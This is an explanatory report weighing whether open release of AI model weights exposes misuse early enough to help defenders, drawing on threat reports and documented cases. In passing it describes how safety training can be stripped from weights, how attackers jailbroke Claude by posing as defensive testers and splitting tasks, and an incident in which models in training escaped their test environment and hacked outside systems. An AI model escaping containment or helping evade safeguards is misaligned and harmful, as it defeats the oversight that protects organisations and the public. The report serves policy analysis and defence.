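# Does open release of powerful AI models reveal misuse early, and does that help defence?

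## What it means to release an AI model openly

Some companies that build large AI models keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the model itself as a set of files that anyone can download and keep.

Some supporters of open release expect people to abuse powerful AI sooner or later. They argue that publishing models openly reveals the abuse early, while it still does limited damage and society has time to build defences before stronger models arrive. This report calls that claimed benefit "early exposure". Critics answer that misuse of a downloaded model is hard to see, that seeing harm does not by itself protect anyone, and that nobody can take a published model back. Both arguments depend on what a developer hands over, and what it gives up, when it publishes a model.

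### Weights, and what their holder can do

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how much importance it gives to different parts of its input. The developer produces the weights through training, a long and costly process that adjusts them using large amounts of data. The trained weights are an ordinary computer file. Those of DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

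An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a hosted model only through its provider's service, either on a website or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and repurpose the model.

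*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between open weights and hosted access: more people can get the model, they can customise it more deeply, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot by default see how it is used. Several of these properties help honest users, but they also help someone who wants to run a fraud in private. Among honest users, a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, a researcher can examine its internals, and a business can rely on a version that no provider will alter or retire.

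Downloading a model is easier than running it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised NVIDIA processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Small models run on a personal computer. People without the hardware for a large model can rent machines from a cloud company or pay a hosting firm to run the model for them. Some use of open-weight models therefore passes through a company's computers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a specialised hosting firm knows which models it is serving and could agree with the developer to do some monitoring. When a model runs on the user's own hardware, no one else is in a position to monitor its use.

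### Safeguards

Developers protect against harmful use by training the model itself to refuse certain requests. When they host the model, they also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, limit the volume of requests and ban users. A provider can improve these measures when someone finds a way past them, or withdraw the model altogether.

Publishing the weights removes the second layer for everyone who runs a private copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo them easily. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a mid-sized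 Llama 2 model for less than $200, without loss of performance. Users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident, through retraining that looks harmless. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models in 2026, safeguards barely hindered the tests.

Legal terms do not reliably prevent people from using open models in forbidden ways. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

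Hosted models are not secure either. Users word prompts to get around their refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking, and a provider may be unable to tell whether a request is malicious. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a request to find flaws in a piece of software, which could come in the same words from the software's owner or from a thief. Unlike a publisher of weights, though, the provider has a record of the request and some power to act on it afterwards.

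Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can take down its own download page and may persuade other sites to do the same, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. In 2023, Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved users, but the weights spread over file-sharing networks.

### Four release choices

Developers can release AI models with different levels of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six, from fully closed to fully open. Public debate tends to treat release as a choice between open and closed, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) later called a "false dichotomy". Four choices cover most of what matters for questions about misuse.

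A developer can keep a model internal, meaning only its own staff can use it. Outsiders then cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, and they know little about what it can do beyond what the developer tells them.

It can host the model for the public, with safeguards around it.

A developer can give selected defenders access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken software's security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to large technology firms, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they would have a "head start" on repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans at that point to make Mythos Preview generally available. A defender-first window is the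 period in which defenders have a model and the public does not.

Or the developer can publish the weights.

A single model can pass through several of these stages, and a developer can combine them. Two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. The November versions keep this arrangement, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted form, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks defenders' identities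 before giving them fuller use of its models.

Open-weight developers can also release a model in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its hosted service on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, noted that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and the company released them on that date. During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could have watched how people used the model and decided to withhold the weights. After the release, it could no longer monitor or withdraw private copies.

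*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) placed the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It placed the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. According to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), the leading open-weight model on cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

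### Earlier than what?

Whether open release exposes misuse "earlier" depends on the alternative it is compared with. Two alternatives matter, and the answer is different for each.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that can break into poorly protected company networks. If the developer keeps it internal, criminals cannot use it and there is no misuse to discover. If the developer either hosts it for public use or publishes its weights in March, the first abuse can happen that month. Hosting therefore exposes misuse sooner than keeping the model internal, as surely as publishing the weights does. If the world learns something from an attack in April, that supports letting the public use the model, but does not by itself support publishing its weights.

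It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights reveals misuse earlier than hosting the model does. Published weights reach people whom a provider would have turned away, and they come without the safeguards a provider runs around a hosted model, so more attempts at misuse may succeed and leave victims who notice. But when people run the weights themselves, the provider has no logs or accounts in which it might spot attempts before anyone is harmed. NTIA observes that modified copies are hard to monitor unless their makers upload them publicly. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of misuse and on who else is watching for it.

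Most open-weight releases of 2026 should be compared with hosting, because the leading open-weight models match closed models that the public has already been using for months with safeguards in place. Publishing the weights can therefore bring forward only the misuse that those safeguards, or the price of access, had been preventing. That may still be a good deal of misuse, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the world would have had no warning without open release.

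The comparison with an internal model applies when a frontier developer is considering withholding a model altogether, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. Even then, outsiders can learn about a danger without anyone being harmed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and defenders learned a great deal from that figure about what an attacker with such a model could do.

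### Smaller in what sense?

Early exposure also includes the claim that the misuse revealed will be smaller than the misuse that would otherwise come later. "Smaller" can mean that each incident does less harm, that there are fewer incidents, or that the incidents involve a less capable model.

Of these, lower capability is almost guaranteed, because models keep improving and one published this year will nearly always be weaker than one published next year. But a weaker model does not necessarily cause less harm. Kapoor and colleagues describe a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, using techniques that were rudimentary even in 2020, when researchers documented it. Weak technology led to a very large number of incidents, and the harm to a single victim could be severe. Conversely, a highly capable model could in principle feature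 in just one attack, which a well-prepared company stops within the hour.

Releasing a model openly can increase the number of incidents because more people are able to cause them. NTIA warned that wide distribution of weights might increase the scale of cyberattacks beyond what law enforcement can handle. An advocate of early exposure might accept many minor incidents to avoid a few grave ones later. That position is coherent, but it depends on each incident doing little harm, which a model's modest capability does not guarantee.

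### Marginal risk

Some people who do harm with an open-weight model would have done the same harm with another tool, so its release did not cause all of that harm. Kapoor and colleagues introduced the term marginal risk into this debate for the risk that open models add beyond a stated baseline, such as existing technology or closed models.

They illustrate marginal risk with fake sexual images. People were making these with Photoshop long before AI could generate them, so the existence of AI-made fakes does not by itself show that open models added any risk. But an open image model adapted to depict a particular person lets users with no editing skill produce many convincing fakes. The marginal risk comes from the additional images and victims, and Kapoor and colleagues judged it considerable.

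How much risk an open release adds depends on the baseline, as does whether it reveals misuse "earlier". A new open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with existing software, but much less compared with a hosted model with unreliable safeguards. The baseline should also include substitutes, which are other ways to get a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, stolen weights or resold access.

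Advocates of open release often argue that a particular publication does little harm because attackers already have substitutes. This argument also weakens the claim that open release exposes misuse early. If attackers already have a good substitute, the new model adds little misuse to discover, unless abuse of the open model is easier to see. A release usually exposes much more misuse only if it enables something people could not readily do before, and then the marginal risk is unlikely to be small.

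Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known kinds of risk and cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its harms. Both limits matter for early exposure of misuse, because it is a claimed benefit of release and would be most useful for dangers that nobody had thought to assess.

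## The case for early exposure and the case against it

The hope that open release will reveal dangers nobody thought to assess depends on several separate claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Open release makes misuse happen sooner, and with weaker models, than it otherwise would.
2. Somebody sees the misuse and can tell others about it.
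3. What they see predicts the later, worse misuse.
4. Seeing it prompts people to act.
5. The defence they build is in place before stronger models spread.
6. The gain exceeds the harm that the release causes, and nobody could have had it more cheaply.

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a model that writes convincing messages in the style of a victim's relatives, and fraudsters start using it that spring. A bank notices the pattern in its customers' complaints. Its staff expect the next models to hold phone conversations in a relative's voice, so they introduce a two-day hold on large transfers to new accounts, and the hold is working when those models arrive. In this case, the first five premises are true. The sixth concerns how much customers lost in the spring and whether the bank could have learned the same thing from a demonstration.

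The first five premises form a chain, so if any one fails for a kind of misuse, the benefit is lost for that kind. All five could also hold for a hosted model, and some of the best-known advocates of learning from real-world use have had hosted models in mind.

### Gradual deployment at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would misuse it, for example for phishing, so it chose what it called a staged release. It first published a small version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones, and in November the full model with 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, the aim was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation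 Models* (2021) describes the aim more broadly, as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

The staged release of GPT-2 revealed very little misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no actual instance. OpenAI learned mostly from research partners, including through two studies that did not depend on real misuse. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

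The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing, or people may have abused it without OpenAI noticing, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Even so, OpenAI (2024) wrote in a submission to NTIA that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. If misuse of open models tends to go unseen, a developer who follows this procedure will keep publishing. If abuse had come to light in September 2019, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version but could not have recalled the smaller ones.

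OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, a much stronger successor to GPT-2, and offered access only through an API. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not easily predict how people would use the model, and that access to an open-source model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Advocates of early exposure see the same difficulty of predicting misuse as a reason to publish.

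The hosted release did expose misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company built its detection around the dangers it expected, such as political disinformation and malware. The company later stopped hundreds of actors, some of whom were advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies, and adapted its detection to what it found. It had also capped output length because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but learned from a pilot study that such caps made little difference to violations. These are a company's findings about its own service, and it had not yet published statistics on the incidents. They are still good evidence that when a provider keeps logs, somebody sees misuse and acts on it (premises 2 and 4).

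OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for gradual deployment, so that people could get used to increasingly powerful systems and work out what they want from them "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped to avoid situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. The company also wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment outweighed the benefits. The document mentions open-sourcing only in passing, alongside the API, as a way of getting more people to use AI.

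OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, calls the policy "iterative deployment" and bases it on the view that AI improves steadily, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. That is premise 3 in another form. The post presented the caution over GPT-2 as a product of an older view that transformative AI would arrive all at once. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected this account, saying that the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, as it later claimed to do with other models. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a more basic criticism in the same article. He said that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and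 change little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from their predecessors.

OpenAI's argument supports giving the public access to models, but only partly supports releasing their weights. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been able to run the models on their own hardware. It has also published the weights of other models, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper, and described both kinds of release as useful.

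### Arguments for publishing the weights

EleutherAI, a research group, set out to build an open model like GPT-3. In *Why release a large language model*, it argued that models of GPT-3's size were clearly not catastrophic, so researchers had a chance to study them before more dangerous ones arrived, and that much of this work required the weights. This partly resembles the case for early exposure, but EleutherAI expected researchers to learn by examining the models, without criminals having to abuse them first. It also argued that withholding such a model was futile, because the published description of GPT-3 had already shown well-funded groups how to build their own.

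One of EleutherAI's claims weakens the case for early exposure. The group guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage. If so, the other 99% commit most of the many small abuses that come to light after a release, and defenders who study those abuses may learn little about the most dangerous actors. EleutherAI also made an exception to its own release policy for models of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

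In 2026, some people who worry about AI catastrophes made a more direct defence of open weights. They argue that somebody will always try to misuse an open model, which reveals roughly how much damage it can do. A model kept inside a laboratory isn't tested this way, so it may become much more dangerous before anyone outside has reason to respond, and it may seem harmless only because nobody has yet given it a bad enough instruction. If developers released each version as they built it, outsiders would try the worst instructions on an earlier, weaker model, and governments could start to react.

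This argument drew on an incident at OpenAI in which models in training escaped their test environment, broke into the company's internal systems and eventually hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who formerly led technical work on AI security at Meta, described it in ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*. The incident shows that a closed laboratory can be badly surprised, but it is weaker evidence that publication would have helped. Saxe pointed out that several AI companies and testing bodies had seen similar escapes in the previous year or so, and that better isolation and routine monitoring would have prevented this one. The people who received those warnings did not act on them, which is a problem for any plan that relies on warnings. The models had also misbehaved without a malicious user, and criminals abusing an earlier version might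 never have revealed that tendency.

Even supporters of early exposure attach conditions. Open-weight models may be too far behind the frontier to give a useful warning. Governments would also have to stop publication before the danger became extreme, and somebody would need to recognise in advance when to do so.

Saxe supports more open-weight releases by American companies, but for a different reason. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July, Saxe (2026) argued that if American companies abandon the open-weight market, organisations in democracies will come to run much of their infrastructure on models under China's indirect control. He admitted that open weights give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but he considered the risk from Chinese control far greater.

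With that phrase, Saxe effectively denied premise 2. He had already explained why in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, where he compared hacking with a hosted model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every cell. The provider logs everything, so being discovered once can expose a hacker's methods, goals and targets. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, removed that risk for anyone able to run it privately.

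Saxe's own plan is to get AI to defenders quickly. He wants companies to offer the strongest hacking abilities widely through closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it rapidly. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can find and repair flaws before releasing it. In July he also thought that AI had so far mostly improved attackers' existing methods, without causing the crisis that supporters of restrictions had predicted. His argument depends on defenders adopting the tools faster than attackers do, not on spotting misuse early or alarming the public.

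### The opposing argument

Critics of early exposure can accept that publishing weights brings misuse forward, but they regard this as a harm. Much of the misuse happens on private machines, where defenders cannot observe it. The cases that do surface come disproportionately from careless people using weak models, so they are a poor guide to what skilled people will do with strong ones. Even a clear warning protects nobody until someone pays for a defence and installs it, and meanwhile the copies stay in circulation and better models arrive. Defenders could have learned most of the same things from testing, hosted access or a defender-first window, all of which let the developer still decide against publishing the weights.

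Objections to premise 2 are the best documented, since OpenAI and Saxe both describe how a provider cannot see what people do with a private copy of its model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, adds that dangerous people can download an open model anonymously. These facts show only that the provider cannot watch for misuse. Victims, police and security companies may still notice an attack, though they may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

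Trager's objection that lessons carry over only between sufficiently similar systems applies to premise 3. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. A defender who had studied only the misuse of earlier models might have prepared for the wrong threats. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that forecasts made without evidence of real misuse can also be wrong, so the objection reduces the value of seeing misuse early but doesn't eliminate it.

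On premise 4, *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post from early 2026, said that small public failures of AI were more likely to precede a catastrophe than many people had once assumed, but that almost nobody was planning how to respond to such a failure. Saxe told ChinaTalk that he knew of no American government body tracking how adversaries use AI, and he proposed an institute to do it. The institute would estimate some of this use statistically, because nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use these models.

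Against premise 5, opponents also argue that the warning comes when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and that defenders have until an open-weight model matches it to prepare. Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. AISI calls it preparation time and, in its hacking tests, measured the gap at four to seven months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026. Publishing weights sooner would shorten it. Both sides want society to see danger early, but they disagree about whether an open release starts or ends the period in which defenders can prepare.

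Premise 6 fails if there is a safer way to gain the same knowledge, and OpenAI has offered two. One is to warn the operators of critical infrastructure or give them access first, much as security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they publish it. The other is to use the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It called this a further argument for iterative deployment, though the model had not yet been released to the public. Internal use is a limited test for misuse because employees are not trying to commit crimes with the model, and outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish.

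Few people conclude that governments should ban open weights. The February post describes open models as an important public good and opposed regulating them at that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, found no acknowledged leader of the campaign against them. Anthropic had endorsed open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while much of the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

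### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that, without a defence, people would do harm at a rate of 1 unit a month at first, and that this rate would double every six months as models improve. The rate at month *t* would then be 2^(*t*/6) units a month, which gives 2 at month 6, 4 at month 12 and 8 at month 18. Defenders need nine months from when they first see the misuse to build a defence, which then stops all further harm.

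Adding up the harm from month *a* to month *b* gives

total harm = (6 / ln 2) × (2^(*b*/6) − 2^(*a*/6)), where 6 / ln 2 is about 8.66.

If a developer releases a model at month 0 and somebody sees the misuse at once, the harm lasts until month 9 and totals 8.66 × (2.83 − 1), or about 16 units. If the first release comes at month 12 and somebody again sees the misuse at once, the harm lasts until month 21 and totals 8.66 × (11.31 − 4), or about 63 units. The delay makes the harm four times as large because the monthly rate of harm is four times as high when the nine months begin.

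If the early release is open-weight and its misuse goes unseen for a year, defenders start work at month 12 and finish at month 21, as they would after a hosted release at month 12. But harm has been accumulating since month 0, so the total is 8.66 × (11.31 − 1), or about 89.

| Release | First sighting | Defence ready | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0, misuse seen at once | Month 0 | Month 9 | about 16 |
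| Month 12, hosted, misuse seen at once | Month 12 | Month 21 | about 63 |
| Month 0, open-weight, misuse unseen for a year | Month 12 | Month 21 | about 89 |

The last two totals differ by 26 units, which is the harm done in the first year without producing any warning. With these numbers, the early open release causes less total harm than the late hosted one only if somebody notices the misuse within a little over nine months.

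Each assumption in the example represents a premise. The low rate at month 0 represents premise 1, that early misuse involves weaker models and does less harm. The date of the first sighting represents premise 2. One defence stops all later harm, which depends on premise 3, that the early misuse resembles what follows. Defenders start work as soon as they see any misuse, which represents premise 4. If they saw it on the first day but waited until it reached 4 units a month, the early release would again result in 89 units of harm. The nine months of building represent premise 5, since a slower defence would let harm from stronger models accumulate.

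Premise 6 compares the totals, but assessing it also requires considering options missing from the table. A hosted release at month 0 would cause the same 16 units of harm as an open one if misuse were seen at once, so the difference between 16 and 63 favours an early release of either kind. Alternatively, the developer could give defenders the model at month 6 and release it to the public at month 12. The defence would then be ready at month 15, after three months of harm totalling about 14 units, provided that no rival released a comparable model in the meantime.

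## Where misuse first appears and who can see it

In the worked example above, the benefit of an early open release depended on how soon somebody noticed the misuse. That depends on where people misuse AI and who can watch them.

### How a provider finds misuse of a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider usually has a record to search. Detection often starts with a classifier, an automated system that scans requests and replies for signs of forbidden use. It can block a request, which may prompt staff to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Investigators followed up and found a platform that was covertly giving dozens of life scientists access to AI models, including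 Anthropic's Claude, from countries where the company does not offer its service.

Investigators then look for links between accounts, websites and people. In one case they found about 70 news sites that looked independent but used the same hosting, and traced them to a single Claude account. Other leads come from outside Anthropic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, tipped the company off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a warning that led investigators to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

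Once the provider understands an operation, it bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to build new detectors. It may also warn victims and the authorities, and publish its findings. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified all of them.

A provider can sometimes act before anyone is harmed. People who run influence operations use AI to plan campaigns and write material before they post it, and Anthropic shut down several operations before they had built an audience. The 70 news sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most drew little response. In June 2026 the company banned a commercial surveillance project that was still in its pilot stage. Supporters of early exposure want this kind of warning, and in these cases it came from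 a provider hosting the model.

### What providers miss

A provider sees only what people do with its own models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' systems. The virus research platform automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Each provider may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of the activity.

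Misuse can be hard to recognise even when the whole conversation is available. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, through which it chatted with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service. Anthropic reported that neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it could be seen from within a conversation.

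Attackers who use stolen access hide their identity as well as their purpose. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password, and a criminal who steals one appears in the logs as the customer who owns it. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A lone French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

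Resellers cause similar trouble. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some business customers also have "zero data retention", meaning that nobody stores the content of their requests. The virus research platform used such a service to hide what its scientists were doing, and its operator regained access within days of being banned.

All of these cases are known because the concealment eventually failed. Nobody can tell from them how many similar operations are still running.

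### How people find misuse of a downloaded model

When someone runs a model on their own hardware, investigators have no provider's log to search, so they have to work backwards from the harm or from whatever the user has left behind.

Victims are often the first to notice misuse, as when an employee reports a strange email or a company discovers that its files are missing. But they usually can't tell what tool was used, because a well-written fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person, a hosted model or a private model wrote it.

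Security analysts can learn more by taking apart malware, the malicious programs attackers install. Malware that calls an AI model while it runs must contain instructions for reaching the model, and often contains the prompts too. If the attacker only used a model to write the malware, the finished code may show no sign of it. Attackers can also keep changing the code. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic could see this process because the group used Claude. If the group had used a private model, defenders would have seen only a series of unfamiliar programs.

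Police may find model files and saved prompts on a computer they have seized. These can be strong evidence, but police obtain them only after identifying a suspect, perhaps long after the crime.

Criminals also advertise AI tools on forums, but the advertisements are unreliable. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) described Xanthorox, a hacking tool sold on darknet forums, as purpose-built to run on private infrastructure. Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models, so a count of private hacking models based on forum posts would have wrongly included it.

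Sites that host open-weight models also hold some traces, such as uploads of modified versions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes methods for identifying which model another was derived from, and for hiding an identifying mark in the weights. It says these methods, like fingerprinting, are useful even though a determined person can get around them. De Gregorio is more pessimistic about tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model, because the user can disable such marks and keep no record of what the model did.

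### The first documented cases

Misuse of hosted models was publicly documented first. OpenAI had been publishing threat reports for two years by February 2026, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The cases that changed the discussion came in summer and autumn 2025, when attackers began using AI to carry out parts of an attack rather than just to give advice.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write ransom notes. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. Anthropic banned the accounts. It did not report when the operation began or whether anyone paid.

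The espionage case followed in mid-September. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, and investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it invented some of its findings, including credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and published the report in November.

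Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found the best-known case of misuse of an open-weight model. On 10 July 2025 it received reports of suspicious emails sent from hacked accounts by people posing as ministry officials. The attachments contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the malware sent written task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands, which the malware ran to collect information about the computer and search for documents to steal. CERT-UA attributed the campaign, with medium confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists the program as the first known malware with AI built directly into its attack in this way.

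The LAMEHUG malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, through a service operated by Hugging Face, with about 270 access tokens. Because the attackers did not run the model privately, a company's servers handled the requests, but the public warning came from CERT-UA, which was acting on reports about the emails.

In August 2025 the security company ESET reported PromptLock as ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay) built around OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype made by researchers at New York University. Analysts had correctly identified malware designed to use an open-weight model, but they could not tell from the sample that its makers were not criminals.

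| Case and date found | Model and access | Who noticed, and how | Time since misuse began | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, June 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic; first clue not published | Not published | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; payments unknown |
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight, through Hugging Face's service | CERT-UA, from reports of suspicious emails | Unknown | Unknown |
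| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, open-weight | ESET, from a malware sample | Not applicable | None; a research prototype |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic, from sustained activity | Not published | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Political hacking, spring 2026 | Claude, through stolen keys | Anthropic; first clue not published | Campaign lasted about a month | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

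These cases give premise 1 little support. The extortion case came to light about a month before LAMEHUG, and Claude did far more in it than Qwen did in the Ukrainian emails. Neither open-weight entry is a confirmed attack by someone running a downloaded model on their own machine. People certainly do misuse downloaded models this way, most clearly to make sexual images, but these early hacking cases do not show that open release makes misuse appear earlier.

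LAMEHUG does resemble what supporters of early exposure hope for. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks noticed its simple code and multiple variants, and concluded that the Russian group was testing new methods on Ukraine rather than mounting a full operation. CERT-UA published its warning on 17 July, a week after the first reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. Defenders could see the trial and describe it quickly because the attackers had put the AI calls inside the malware and emailed it to their targets.

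The timing column is nearly empty, although the argument for early exposure depends most on those figures. Without start dates, nobody can tell whether misuse of hosted models typically goes unnoticed for days or for months, let alone compare that delay with the delay for private copies.

The 2026 evidence more strongly supports the idea that misuse appears first with weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and traced the hacking cases in its report to the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Again, these models were hosted rather than openly released. But Fable and Mythos have stronger safeguards against hacking, which may have pushed attackers towards the weaker models.

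### More misuse, or misuse that is easier to see?

Most of the detailed cases involve hosted models, but that could reflect where people are able to look. The number of cases on record is roughly

recorded cases = actual cases × the share that somebody detects and publishes.

Recorded cases can't show on their own whether misuse is more common with hosted or open-weight models, because nobody has measured how much more likely investigators are to detect and publish a hosted case. Suppose the record contains ten hosted cases for every open-weight one. Hosted misuse is twice as common as open-weight misuse if investigators are five times as likely to detect and publish a hosted case, but only half as common if they are twenty times as likely.

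Some of the difference is probably real. Criminals go to considerable trouble to reach hosted models, even though they could download others for free. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased version of Claude, but never got it. Even the makers of Xanthorox, who advertised an independent model, were using commercial ones. Presumably hosted models were better or easier to use. But a provider's reports cover only attackers who used its service, so they would miss criminals who were satisfied with a private model.

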